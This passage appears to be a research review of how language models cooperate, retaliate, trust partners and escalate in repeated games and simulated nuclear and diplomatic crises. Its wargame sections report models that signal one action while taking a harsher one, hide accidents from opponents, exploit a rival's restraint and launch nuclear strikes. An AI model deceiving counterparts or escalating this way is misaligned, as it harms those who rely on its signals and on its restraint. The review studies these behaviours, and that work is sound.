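Some outcomes hardly ever occur in actual matches, so Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, described a previous round to each model and asked for its next move. The prompt labelled the options L and R, gave the usual 5, 3, 1, 0 payoffs, and didn't mention the prisoner's dilemma. They asked each model 50 times about each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round and 50 times about the opening move.

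Four of the five models always opened by cooperating, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 41 times out of 50. All five always cooperated after mutual cooperation. After being exploited, four always defected, and only Llama 3.3 70B sometimes forgave, 13 times out of 50. As in the worked example, the models differed mostly in what they did after defecting themselves:

| | Cooperated after exploiting | Closest classic rule | Rounds to recover |
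|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 27 of 50 | between win-stay-lose-shift and Forgiver | 3 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 49 of 50 | generous tit-for-tat | 4 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 1 of 50 | win-stay-lose-shift | 10 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 50 of 50 | Forgiver | only after another error |
| **GPT-4o** | 0 of 50 | grim trigger | never |

Forgiver defects after being exploited and cooperates after everything else. Generous tit-for-tat is tit-for-tat that sometimes cooperates after the other player defects. The last column repeats the earlier calculation for two copies of each model. For GPT-5, the calculation assumes that the model always cooperates after mutual defection, as both of the rules it resembles do. Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated after mutual defection only 21 times out of 50, so it recovers more slowly than pure win-stay-lose-shift would.

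Forgiver doesn't end the cycle of retaliation that follows a single mistake. If one copy of Claude Sonnet 4 defects by accident, the other retaliates in the next round while the first goes back to cooperating, and they keep swapping roles as two tit-for-tat players would. Unlike with tit-for-tat, any further error ends the alternation, because even if it leads to mutual defection, both players cooperate in the following round. When errors are rare, two Forgiver players spend about half their time cooperating and half alternating, so they average about 2.75 points a round, compared with 2.25 for two tit-for-tat players.

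Pal and colleagues also computed tournaments between the five inferred rules under 15 variations of the game, and Claude Sonnet 4's rule won 12. Almost every model opened by cooperating and kept cooperating with a cooperative partner, so these tournaments provide little evidence about how well the rules recover from mistakes.

When the prompt included two past rounds instead of one, Claude Sonnet 4 defected even after a round of mutual cooperation if the partner had exploited it in the round before that. It punished exploitation for longer than its one-round rule implies, so the recovery times above may not hold for agents that see a full history.

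When told that the game had a chance of ending, Llama 3.3 70B switched from generous tit-for-tat to grim trigger, whether the chance was 1% or 50%. Claude Sonnet 4 followed the Forgiver strategy throughout. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved roughly as theory predicts, cooperating less as the game became more likely to end.

Researchers can also get a full rule by having a model write one before the game starts, as Willis, Du and Leibo (2025) did. The format of their prompt affected whether aggressive or cooperative strategies did better.

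### How well the classic names fit

Han and colleagues ran 10,000 games in which each model played a copy of itself, and checked every player's moves against four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift. If none matched exactly, they used a small neural network trained on simulated games to pick the most similar one.

The network assigned nearly all the tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift labels. Of the records labelled tit-for-tat, 94.6% didn't exactly match any of the four rules, nor did 97.1% of those labelled win-stay-lose-shift. Most exact matches were with always cooperate and always defect, which don't involve reciprocity. Grim trigger wasn't among the options, so a grim player would have received some other label.

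Han and colleagues therefore also measured reciprocity without using labels. They calculated how much a model's cooperation depends on its partner's last move and how much it depends on its own. Tit-for-tat depends only on the partner's last move, while grim trigger depends equally on both. All five models depended more on their own last move than on their partner's, though only modestly more for Claude Haiku 4.5. Qwen3 235B cooperated less after its partner cooperated than after its partner defected.

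A tendency to repeat one's own moves would make retaliation harder to stop, since an agent that had started defecting would tend to keep defecting even if its partner cooperated. But the study's design probably exaggerates this tendency. Half the players were told to be cooperative and half to be selfish, and the analysis pooled them. If one group mostly cooperates and the other mostly defects, a player's last move will predict its next one even if the last move has no influence on the next.

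### How much the prompt changes the results

Rewording the prompt can greatly change how much some models cooperate even when the game stays the same, which shouldn't happen if they follow a settled rule of reciprocity. When Ye and colleagues reformatted GPT-5.2's persona, its cooperation changed by 75 points. Across three formats of the same persona, cooperation between two copies of a model varied by up to 78 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Describing the game in neutral, moral or risk-related terms changed cooperation by only 3 to 9 points in these three models, and changing the format of the history had no statistically significant effect on them.

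*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, an earlier paper by the same group (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), shows that the change can be nearly complete. Against a program that always cooperates, GPT-5.2 earned 2 points more per round when the persona was in a table than when it was in a plain paragraph. Cooperating with that program earns 3 points and defecting earns 5, so 2 is the largest possible gap, and the model must have cooperated in practically every round with the paragraph and defected in practically every round with the table.

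Both papers report overall cooperation, which doesn't show whether a model retaliated more harshly or defected from the start. Pal and colleagues' method can distinguish the two because it elicits a model's whole rule. They repeated it after adding single sentences to their prompt. "Maximize your own number of points" made Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro defect almost always, whatever the partner did. "Think about fair outcomes" moved all five models towards Forgiver.

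It's hard to predict how a sentence in the prompt will affect cooperation. Payne and Alloui-Cros told their models to maximise their total score, and the models still cooperated after nearly every round of mutual cooperation unless the game was likely to end immediately. In Han and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3 235B and Grok 4.20 cooperated more when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative. For Qwen3 235B, the difference was 68 percentage points at most of the payoff scales and 91 at the smallest ones. Multiplying the payoffs by different amounts also moved Grok's cooperation rate between 27% and 91%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's stayed between 37% and 45%.

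Llama 3.3 70B is the clearest case of one model yielding incompatible results. It played generous tit-for-tat under Pal and colleagues' basic prompt, but grim trigger when the prompt stated a chance of the game ending. In the 25-model comparison, it cooperated after only 14.3% of its partner's cooperative moves. When Liu and colleagues had it play without reasoning first, it cooperated in every round, regardless of how many past rounds the prompt included (from zero to eighty).

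A model's overall cooperation rate also varies between experiments. Payne and Alloui-Cros measured about 88% for GPT-4o mini and 85% for Gemini 2.5 Flash when each round had a 10% chance of being the last. In the 25-model comparison, which used different opponents and announced the final round in most games, the rates were 50.3% and 28.5%. That comparison also showed large changes between model generations. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, though the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. Replacing a model with its successor can therefore change how an agent responds to its partners, even if the prompt stays the same.

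## How agents interpret a partner's harmful act

A record of play shows that a partner did harm, but not why. The harm has at least three possible explanations. The partner may have made a mistake. It may have acted deliberately because its instructions conflict with the other agent's goals, as when one user wants a file kept and another wants the disk cleared. Or it may be hostile, willing to harm the other agent for its own gain. Research on how people assign blame makes similar distinctions. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that acting deliberately does not by itself show an intention to cause harm.

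Forgiving an accident can prevent a cycle of retaliation, and retaliating may deter a hostile partner. But a partner with conflicting instructions may repeat the harm whether it is forgiven or met with retaliation, until someone changes the instructions. These causes are easy to confuse. An agent working on shared software may mistake the effects of conflicting instructions for sabotage, and an accident in a simulated nuclear crisis can look like an attack.

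### How much a single act should count

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of partners mean well and do harm only by mistake, in 2% of rounds. Another 15% have conflicting instructions and do harm in 20% of rounds. The remaining 5% are hostile and do harm in 50% of rounds.

Bayes' rule multiplies each type's share of partners by the probability that a partner of that type would produce the observed record. If a new partner does harm in the first round, the three products are 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.016, 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.030 and 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.025. They add up to 0.071, so the probability of an accident is 0.016/0.071, or 23%. The same method gives the other rows:

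| What the agent has seen | Accident | Conflicting instructions | Hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in the first round | 23% | 42% | 35% |
| The same, if well-meaning partners err in 10% of rounds | 59% | 22% | 19% |
| Harm in each of the first two rounds | 2% | 32% | 66% |
| Ten harmless rounds, then harm | 80% | 20% | under 1% |
| Ten harmless rounds, then harm twice | 28% | 70% | 1% |

Ten harmless rounds almost rule out hostility, because a hostile partner would go ten rounds without causing harm only about once in a thousand times. If the partner then causes harm twice, conflicting instructions become the most likely explanation. An agent that considered only accidents and hostility would instead put the probability of an accident at about 96%.

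This calculation assumes that partners never change type. If a well-meaning partner can turn hostile, an old record counts for less. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, allow the partner's intention to change from round to round. Let p be the probability, before the agent sees the move, that the partner intends to cooperate, and let ε be the chance that a move comes out wrong. After a defection, an accident is the likelier explanation only if

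pε > (1 − p)(1 − ε), which simplifies to p > 1 − ε.

With a 5% error rate, an agent must already be more than 95% sure of its partner's good intentions to attribute a single defection to error. An agent that considers several rounds together can be more tolerant. Mahadew and Shock's simulated agents, which were not language models and knew the true error rate, could attribute up to two defections in five rounds to error.

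These agents cooperated more with tit-for-tat than did agents that took every defection at face value. When two of them played each other, however, cooperation fell to about 25% as the error rate rose from 10% to 15%. They could still tell errors from intended defections about as well as before. But retaliation is intended even when an error provoked it, and each agent correctly recognised the other's retaliation as deliberate. Interpreting each act correctly is therefore not always enough to prevent a loop of retaliation.

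### Trust in a partner that makes mistakes

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured language models' trust in a partner by how much they spent on checking the partner's work. In Chen's survival game, four agents need a four-part password to escape. Each agent knows the answer to one arithmetic puzzle, which supplies one part. For the other parts, it can see which agents have endorsed an answer but not the answer itself.

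In each round, an agent can pass, pay one of its four coins to see another puzzle and solve it, or volunteer a complete password. A correct password frees all surviving agents, while a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates an agent at random. Each agent that escapes scores its remaining coins.

Three of the agents are copies of the model under test. The fourth, D, is a script that gives right or wrong answers in games Chen chose in advance. The other agents can only infer that D was wrong from conflicting endorsements or from the death of a volunteer.

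Some models check a lot whoever their partner is. Chen therefore compared each model with a memoryless copy of itself, which had the same prompt but no running summary of earlier games. If a model with memory checks less than its memoryless copy, the difference reflects what it has learned about its teammates. The last two columns give the share of all checks aimed at D:

| | Checks per game, no memory | Checks, D always right | Checks, D wrong in game 1 | Aimed at D, no memory | Aimed at D, D wrong in game 1 |
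|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 24% | 25% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 24% | 25% |
| **GPT-5.1** | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 7% | 48% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3% | 28% |
| **GPT-5.4 mini** | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 14% | 20% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 26% | 22% |

With a reliable D, the first four models cut their checking by roughly 60% to 85%. GPT-5.4 mini cut back less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly at all.

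Trust recovered more slowly than it formed. Models cut back their checking within a few games when the partner was reliable, but when the partner made an error in game 1, most were still checking more than that at the end of the 11-game run. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked about as often as its memoryless copy, so a single error cancelled out the benefit of ten correct games. Sonnet, however, checked no more on average than it did with a flawless partner.

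After D made a single error, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro focused their checks on D. Opus checked everyone more, including teammates that had made no mistakes, and Chen groups Sonnet with Opus. This difference between the models did not hold when D was wrong in both of the first two games. In that case, Opus aimed 53% of its checks at D and Sonnet 57%.

When D's two errors came in games 1 and 5 instead, those shares were only 37% and 24%. The total number of checks hardly changed, so the timing affected whom the models suspected, not how much they checked. Chen suggests that two consecutive errors are easier to condense into "D is unreliable" in the running summary. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect, because the average for the spread-out errors includes three games in which D had been wrong only once. This could explain part of the gap for Opus but not for Sonnet, which targeted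 D no more after two spread-out errors than after one.

A good record before the errors seems to have made Opus less likely to aim its checks at D. In games 9 to 11, Opus aimed 39% of its checks at D when the errors had come in games 4 and 5, and 55% when they had come in games 1 and 2. GPT-5.1 aimed 92% at D after the later errors and 82% after the earlier ones, perhaps only because it reacted more to recent errors.

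Constant suspicion made agents less likely to survive. In the runs where D made errors, Gemini 2.5 Flash's agents survived 44% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1's. Among Gemini's agents, 99% of deaths happened because nobody volunteered a password.

Chen's game measures trust in a partner's competence. D has no motives, and checking its work does not harm it, so the results can't show whether a suspicious model would also retaliate. The samples are small too, with ten runs for each pattern of errors and five with a reliable partner.

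Newer models mostly adjust to a partner's record in the right direction, but not always by the right amount. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models 324 scenarios whose stated probabilities and costs determined the best decision at every step. GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions in a scenario correctly 97% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 62% of the time. In one scenario, the best choice was to keep a basic contract after a partner succeeded and switch to a performance contract after it failed. Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash responded to the evidence but bought too much protection in both cases, choosing the performance contract after a success and a more expensive guaranteed contract after a failure.

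### From judging the partner to choosing a move

Language models do not seem especially quick to see malice when they judge people. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) asked the open model Gemma 4 12B to explain why an employee had either reported colleagues for misleading customers or kept quiet. Human participants mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues in 8.5% to 16.3% of their answers, depending on the version of the story. Gemma mentioned one in at most 1%. When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, Gemma's figure rose to between 55% and 93%.

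Gemma was an observer here, not the victim, and the employee was human. Still, the result suggests that how a model interprets a motive depends heavily on whether the prompt includes a reason for malice. In a repeated game, a history full of defections could provide that reason.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues tracked how a model judged its opponent during a 30-round match. They cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked which of five strategies the opponent was using and what move the model would make. The probabilities the model gave to each answer showed how its judgement and its intended move developed within a round.

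The researchers did not compare the model immediately before and after a single betrayal, but it got worse at recognising tit-for-tat as a match went on. The average probability it gave to the correct strategy fell from 0.56 in the first ten rounds to 0.43 in the last ten, while the probability of defecting rose from 0.55 to 0.73. In 94.6% of the rounds that ended with a wrong guess about tit-for-tat, the model had reached the right answer earlier in its reasoning.

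In round 10 of one match, the model was almost certain that it faced tit-for-tat. It then reviewed the history and wrote, "But in Round 3, I Defected again". Within eight sentences, it had dropped the correct explanation and started leaning towards defection, even though noticing its own earlier defection should have made tit-for-tat's retaliation easier to recognise.

The model's judgement of its opponent helped predict its own move in the same round. For all five opponents, changes in the judgement predicted later changes in the intended move better than the reverse. The judgement typically settled 29% of the way through the reasoning against an opponent that always defects, compared with 88% against tit-for-tat. The choice of move did not settle until about 98% of the way through. The researchers did not test whether a judgement in one round predicts moves in later rounds.

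To find concepts that the model might be using without writing them down, the researchers also estimated which words its intermediate layers were pushing it towards. These estimates included words about punishment in 70% of reasoning segments against tit-for-tat and 56% against an opponent that always defects. In about 70% of rounds, such words appeared in the layers but never in the written reasoning. Words about exploitation are harder to interpret. They were more common against an opponent that always cooperates than against one that always defects, so they may reflect an opportunity to exploit the partner as well as a fear of being exploited.

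### How memory keeps a grievance alive

The form of the history determines how long a past defection stays in the prompt. A full log keeps every defection. A window of recent rounds drops each one after a fixed number of rounds, and a summary keeps whatever its writer considered important.

A short window can remove the cause of a conflict from the prompt while the conflict continues. The two tit-for-tat players from earlier started retaliating after A defected by mistake in round 3. With a ten-round window, that mistake is gone from the prompt by round 14, but ten retaliatory defections are still there. A language model could then no longer find out that the conflict began with an accident. The defections would all disappear from the prompt only if both sides stopped defecting for ten rounds.

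Liu and colleagues showed that cooperation depends on the content of the history as well as its length. In a trust game, where cooperating means taking a risk on the partner, they kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. They also paired agents that saw 80 rounds with agents that saw only two. In the Llama 4 Scout pair, the agent with the longer history cooperated 28 percentage points less than its partner.

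With longer histories, the models wrote less about trust and future cooperation (57% less in GPT-OSS-20B), but not much more about betrayal and risk. Reasoning about the history could also reduce cooperation. With 80 rounds in the prompt, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 6.9% of the time in the trust game when it reasoned first and 100% when it did not.

Models also cooperated less when they had no history at all. In the prisoner's dilemma, five of the seven models cooperated between 3% and 54% of the time with no history, but in practically every round when shown at least one past round.

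Remembering even one past encounter can reduce cooperation if the history starts badly. In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) had 100 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash move around a plane and play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. About half started as defectors, and each had an assigned personality. Cooperation averaged 90% when the agents saw no past encounters, 26% when they saw the last one with each neighbour and 8% when they saw the last three. The agents' written reasons also became more negative with longer histories. Cooperation mostly persisted without assigned personalities, so the model's instructions affect how it interprets past encounters.

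Ye and colleagues found that reformatting the same history had little clear effect, but they did not test replacing the log with a summary. Such a summary can turn "D was wrong in games 1 and 2" into "D is unreliable", and without the log, a later reader cannot reconsider that judgement.

An agent's own notes might preserve a grievance after the log is gone. *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 workshop paper by Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues, tested four models over 20 rounds against a program that always defects. From round 14, the models received either the full history, the history without the partner's defections, or only the last three or seven rounds. Cooperation fell by 4 to 7 percentage points in every condition, including the one with the full history. But the partner kept defecting, so a model that tried cooperating again would soon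 have had new reason to stop.

In half the runs, the agents also wrote reflections, which stayed in the prompt when the researchers deleted the defections. Cooperation then fell by 9.3 points with reflections and 0.8 without them. This only weakly supports the idea that written judgements keep influencing agents after the evidence for them is gone. Even when the researchers left the history intact, cooperation fell by 7.8 points with reflections and 2.9 without them.

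## Escalation in simulated international crises

Researchers have mostly used wargames to study escalation among language-model agents. In these games, players act as governments in a crisis and choose from actions that range from diplomacy to nuclear war. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described a ranking of such actions as an escalation ladder in the 1960s.

### Two early wargames

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had eight copies of one model run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without safety training. Each action had a score, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. All five models escalated at the start, even in the neutral scenario, where no country had attacked another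 beforehand. None de-escalated significantly later, and all kept building up their militaries. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10 to 26. Nuclear strikes made up about 0.2% of actions there for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 and 7% for the GPT-4 without safety training, while the ordinary GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one. GPT-3.5 once justified a full nuclear attack as a way to neutralise a rival's new arsenal. The score totals a country's actions for each day regardless of their target, so it can't show who was retaliating against whom.

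Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts in 48 teams, and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate similar teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. Some of the models' other choices were more aggressive than the experts'. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference. The game had only two moves, and a team's first move did not affect the situation it faced in the second, so no team faced the consequences of its own aggression. The second move came close to testing reciprocity, because China sought either to escalate or to keep the status quo, and the experts and all three models responded differently in the two cases.

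### A nuclear crisis with thirty options

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in a much longer crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

The ladder had 30 options. The models saw a description of each option but not the value Payne had assigned to it:

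| Part of the ladder | Options | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender | 8 | −5 to −95 |
| Return to the start line | 1 | 0 |
| Diplomatic, economic and conventional military pressure | 11 | 3 to 100 |
| Nuclear signalling up to limited nuclear use | 5 | 125 to 450 |
| Wider nuclear strikes and threats against cities | 4 | 575 to 950 |
| Strategic nuclear war | 1 | 1000 |

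Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next action. It then declared a signal (the action it said it would take) and chose its real action, which could be different. Both sides acted at the same time and saw each other's signals and actions only on the next turn, so a signal could not warn the opponent about the action it accompanied. It could only affect the opponent's trust in later signals.

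The prompt showed the opponent's signals and actions from the last five turns. A nuclear-level action that went far beyond the opponent's signal stayed in the prompt for longer, with a weight that faded by about 15% a turn.

The side that chose the higher action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. Actions from nuclear signalling upwards also had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that raised them one to three rungs on the ladder, and only the side that had the accident knew the increase was accidental.

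### What the models did

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached limited nuclear use or a higher rung, although two of the higher rungs are threats rather than strikes. Strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents pushed GPT-5.2 into it twice, from rungs 725 and 950.

No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the start line, which they did 45 times, about 7% of their moves.

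Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions that had a following turn, and after 18% of those at or above limited nuclear use. The second figure is 14% (4 of 28) in another count in the same paper. These percentages don't establish Payne's conclusion that crossing a nuclear threshold typically provoked counter-escalation, because an opponent that stayed on the same rung also counts as not de-escalating, and staying level with a rival is what tit-for-tat would do. Payne also doesn't report how often opponents de-escalated after milder actions. If they did so about 25% of the time, nuclear actions made de-escalation neither more nor less likely.

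There were 46 accidents across 18 of the 21 games. The prompt invited models to consider telling the opponent about an accident, but none did. Some instead planned to take advantage of having seemed reckless. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. Payne calls this a fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain others' actions by their character and overlook their circumstances.

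That judgement is a little harsh. Payne's figures imply that models went at least 50 points beyond their signals in about 105 moves, and at most 46 of those can have been accidents. An opponent that assumed any one of them was deliberate would have been right more often than not. Claude in particular often exceeded its signals. Its actions matched them 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but went beyond them 70% of the time between 200 and 500 on the ladder and 60% of the time above that. Because no model reported an accident, an opponent had little basis for telling one from a deliberate overshoot.

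### What restraint led to

GPT-5.2 was much more restrained than Claude and Gemini in the games without a deadline, and it lost all four that it played. Its average action in these games was 78 on the ladder, compared with 187 for Claude and 183 for Gemini. Over the whole tournament, GPT-5.2 made 241 conditional threats, seven times as many as Claude, but often failed to carry them out. Claude wrote during play that GPT-5.2's repeated retreats undermined its threats.

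These losses fit the deterrence model, in which an aggressor takes restraint as weakness and pushes further. A reciprocating opponent would have responded to restraint with restraint, so the losses don't look like reciprocity.

In one game between Claude and Gemini, Gemini returned Claude's restraint, and Claude then exploited it. The scenario included a warning to each side that the other was preparing a nuclear first strike. Claude opened by returning to the start line. On turn 4 it de-escalated, describing the situation as a spiral in which each side mistakes the other's defensive preparations for an attack. Gemini de-escalated in response. Claude then gradually out-escalated Gemini and won.

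Claude also recognised a spiral when it played itself, but escalated anyway. On turn 5, one copy wrote that the two sides were in "an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral". It then chose an expanded nuclear campaign (725 on the ladder) because backing down would show every rival that pressure works. The game ended two turns later. Unlike the states in the spiral model, Claude recognised the spiral and still chose the firmness that the deterrence model recommends.

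How far a crisis escalated depended heavily on who was playing. Payne compares three games that used the same scenario, in which allies were watching for signs of weakness:

| Players | Highest action | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude and Gemini** | 850 | 16 |
| **GPT-5.2 and Claude** | 575 | 19 |
| **GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2** | 125 | 40 |

The two copies of GPT-5.2 never went beyond nuclear signalling, although one of them slowly lost territory throughout.

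Payne suggests that Claude's game against itself escalated quickly because each copy believed the other's threats, which made both more aggressive. The GPT-5.2 copies also rated each other as highly credible, yet they stayed restrained for 40 turns. The two games used different scenarios, and Payne ran each only once, so there is no way to tell how much credibility affected escalation.

### Why mutual restraint had little to offer

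Every game had a winner. If neither side reached a five-point lead, the one with more territory at the end won, so one side's gain was always the other's loss. Neither side gained anything when both held back or when both escalated equally.

In the prisoner's dilemma, this would mean that mutual cooperation (R) pays no more than mutual defection (P). The threshold for grim trigger, (T − R)/(T − P), then equals 1, so even a threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain cooperation if the game has any chance of ending.

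Payne's game is slightly less bleak. Fighting wears down both sides' forces, and a model may treat avoiding nuclear war as a goal in itself, as GPT-5.2's reasoning suggests it did. But neither affects who wins, except that weaker forces may make later fighting harder. A side gains territory if it launches a full nuclear strike while the other holds back.

The prompts also discouraged restraint. The alliance scenario warned that looking weak would drive allies to the rival side, and the first-strike scenario said that success required "decisive nuclear action". Payne finds it puzzling that no model conceded anything, and suggests that training may make it easier for models to learn to escalate than to capitulate, or that models may treat any concession as ruinous for their reputation. A simpler explanation is that conceding meant losing territory, and the scenarios described backing down or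 losing as a disaster.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when the scenario set a deadline. It played in eight of the 12 games with deadlines, which ranged from 12 to 20 turns. Its average action rose from 78 to 200, and it won six of the eight. In a contest for mineral deposits, it was behind on the final turn, wrote that there was "no future turn to recover", and won by using a nuclear weapon. In two other games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint just before a strike that decided the game.

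The theory of repeated games predicts this for a known last round. But only certain scenarios had deadlines, and those also tended to have higher stakes, such as the overthrow of the government or a winner-takes-all contest. Payne acknowledges that the effects of the deadline and the scenario can't be fully separated.

Even in the games without a deadline, the models were told that play would stop after 40 turns. One of Claude's games against GPT-5.2 lasted that long. On turn 40, Claude signalled that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward (175 on the ladder) but instead threatened GPT-5.2's cities (850).

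The number of games is also very small. Three of GPT-5.2's four losses without a deadline were to Claude, the strongest player in those games, which makes the overall change in its win rate hard to interpret. Against Claude alone, which is a fairer comparison, GPT-5.2 lost all three games without a deadline and won all three with one. If the deadline made no difference, its three wins in those six games would still all fall in the games with a deadline one time in 20.

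### What a test of tit-for-tat would need

The tournament shows models escalating while their opponents escalate, but it does not show how much of this is retaliation. A proper test would start with payoffs that make both sides better off if they both hold back. Without such payoffs, a model that does not reciprocate restraint may simply be playing well.

The opponent should also be a program that the researcher controls. On a ladder, the equivalent of tit-for-tat is a program that begins peacefully and then repeats the rung its opponent last chose. Researchers could run the same model against this program, a second that always answers one rung lower, and a third that always answers one rung higher, to see whether the model matches the harm it receives, lets the conflict die down or adds to it. A fourth program that escalates whatever the model does would show when the model starts to retaliate.

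To estimate the response multiplier k, researchers would also need to measure harm. Payne's values rank the actions, but there is no reason to think an action at 850 does twice the harm of one at 425. The prompt could state the damage each action causes, for instance in lives or money. Without such a measure, researchers can still count how often a response ranks higher than the action it answers.

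When players move simultaneously, it is harder to tell whether a move is a response to the opponent's earlier moves, because a model acts on what it expects as well as on what has happened. In Payne's game, each model had to predict its opponent's move and explain its own choice in relation to that prediction. GPT-5.2's predictions were too low by 43 points on average, and Gemini's were too high by 55. Two players that each expect the other to escalate can both escalate without provocation. If they took turns, each would know what the other had just done.

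Payne's accidents could already provide part of the test. They happened at random after a model had chosen its action and rated the risk of miscalculation, so they serve as unplanned provocations. Researchers could compare opponents' responses after an accident with their responses after the same choice went as intended, to see how much a few extra rungs of escalation change the response. With only 46 accidents the estimate would be rough, but it would measure retaliation much more directly than the percentages Payne reports.

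The tournament should also be larger, with many runs of each pairing. The same scenario should appear with and without a deadline, and with a random chance of ending after each turn.

### Whether early escalation feeds on itself

In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) ran far more games than Payne, but each lasted only five rounds. Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, took turns playing the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in a dispute over American pressure to acquire Greenland. The models chose from eight actions, four of which were escalatory: military posturing, economic pressure, aggressive rhetoric, and threatening to leave or weaken an alliance.

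Games that began with escalation tended to escalate further, while those that began with cooperative offers tended to stay cooperative. Retaliation could explain this pattern, but so could differences between the games. When the prompt presented an American takeover as a real possibility, the share of escalatory actions rose from 10.7% to 28.6% in the English-language games. The share also varied by model, from 8.4% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 31.7% for Kimi K2.6. A game with such a prompt or with more escalatory models is more likely to have escalation both at the start and later, even if no model reacts to another's actions. Adl and Williams don't quantify the pattern, so it isn't clear how much of it would remain among games with the same prompt and players.

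The data also have serious problems. About a third of the game files, but only about 12% of the English-language ones, appear to come from a mock program that stood in for the models. When a call to a model failed, as happened in 9% to 14% of rounds depending on the model, the simulator recorded a cooperative offer. If these failures were concentrated in the same games, they would make cooperation look more persistent than it was.

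Adl and Williams also estimated reciprocity more directly, by measuring whether a model favoured actions that helped others after a cooperative move and actions that hurt them after an escalatory one. All eight models did so to some extent in the English-language games. The estimates were highest for Claude Opus 4.7, Mistral Large 3, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the researchers excluded games with failed calls, the estimates for DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.2 and Kimi K2.6 changed sign. The evidence for reciprocity is therefore reasonable for the four models with the highest estimates and weak for the others. Even for those four, the estimates are informative mainly about direction and ranking, because the method recovered effect sizes poorly in simulated data.

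Hostility may not always spread. Adl and Williams expected more escalation when they cast Russia as a spoiler that tries to disrupt cooperation, but the escalation rate fell from 22.2% to 16.1%. They suggest that an obvious troublemaker may have led the others to show restraint and appeal to international institutions.

### Prompts and settings that reduce escalation

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested whether ordinary users can make a model less aggressive. They reran the neutral scenario from Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small open model that they chose because they expected it to escalate easily. They either lowered the sampling temperature, which makes the output less random, or added a short passage to the prompt. Each version ran ten times:

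| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Advice drawn from research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Reflect on balancing objectives and risk | 4.61 | 28% |
| Reflect on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The lowest temperature and the de-escalation prompt each cut violent escalation by more than 80%. Average escalation scores fell less because they include milder actions such as military posturing, which dropped by more than 40%. The de-escalation prompt also eliminated nuclear strikes, which were already rare. Neither change prevented escalation altogether. By the last day, the average score was 6.7 with the lowest temperature and 6.5 with the prompt, compared with 11.1 without either change.

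At a low temperature, a model seldom picks an extreme action to which it assigns a low probability. This limits escalation only if the most likely action is mild. Akata and colleagues ran GPT-4 at a temperature of 0, and it still never cooperated again after the other player defected once. The de-escalation prompt instead has the model write private thoughts about "de-escalation strategies to reduce risk" before it acts. This instruction makes it fairly clear what kind of action the user wants.

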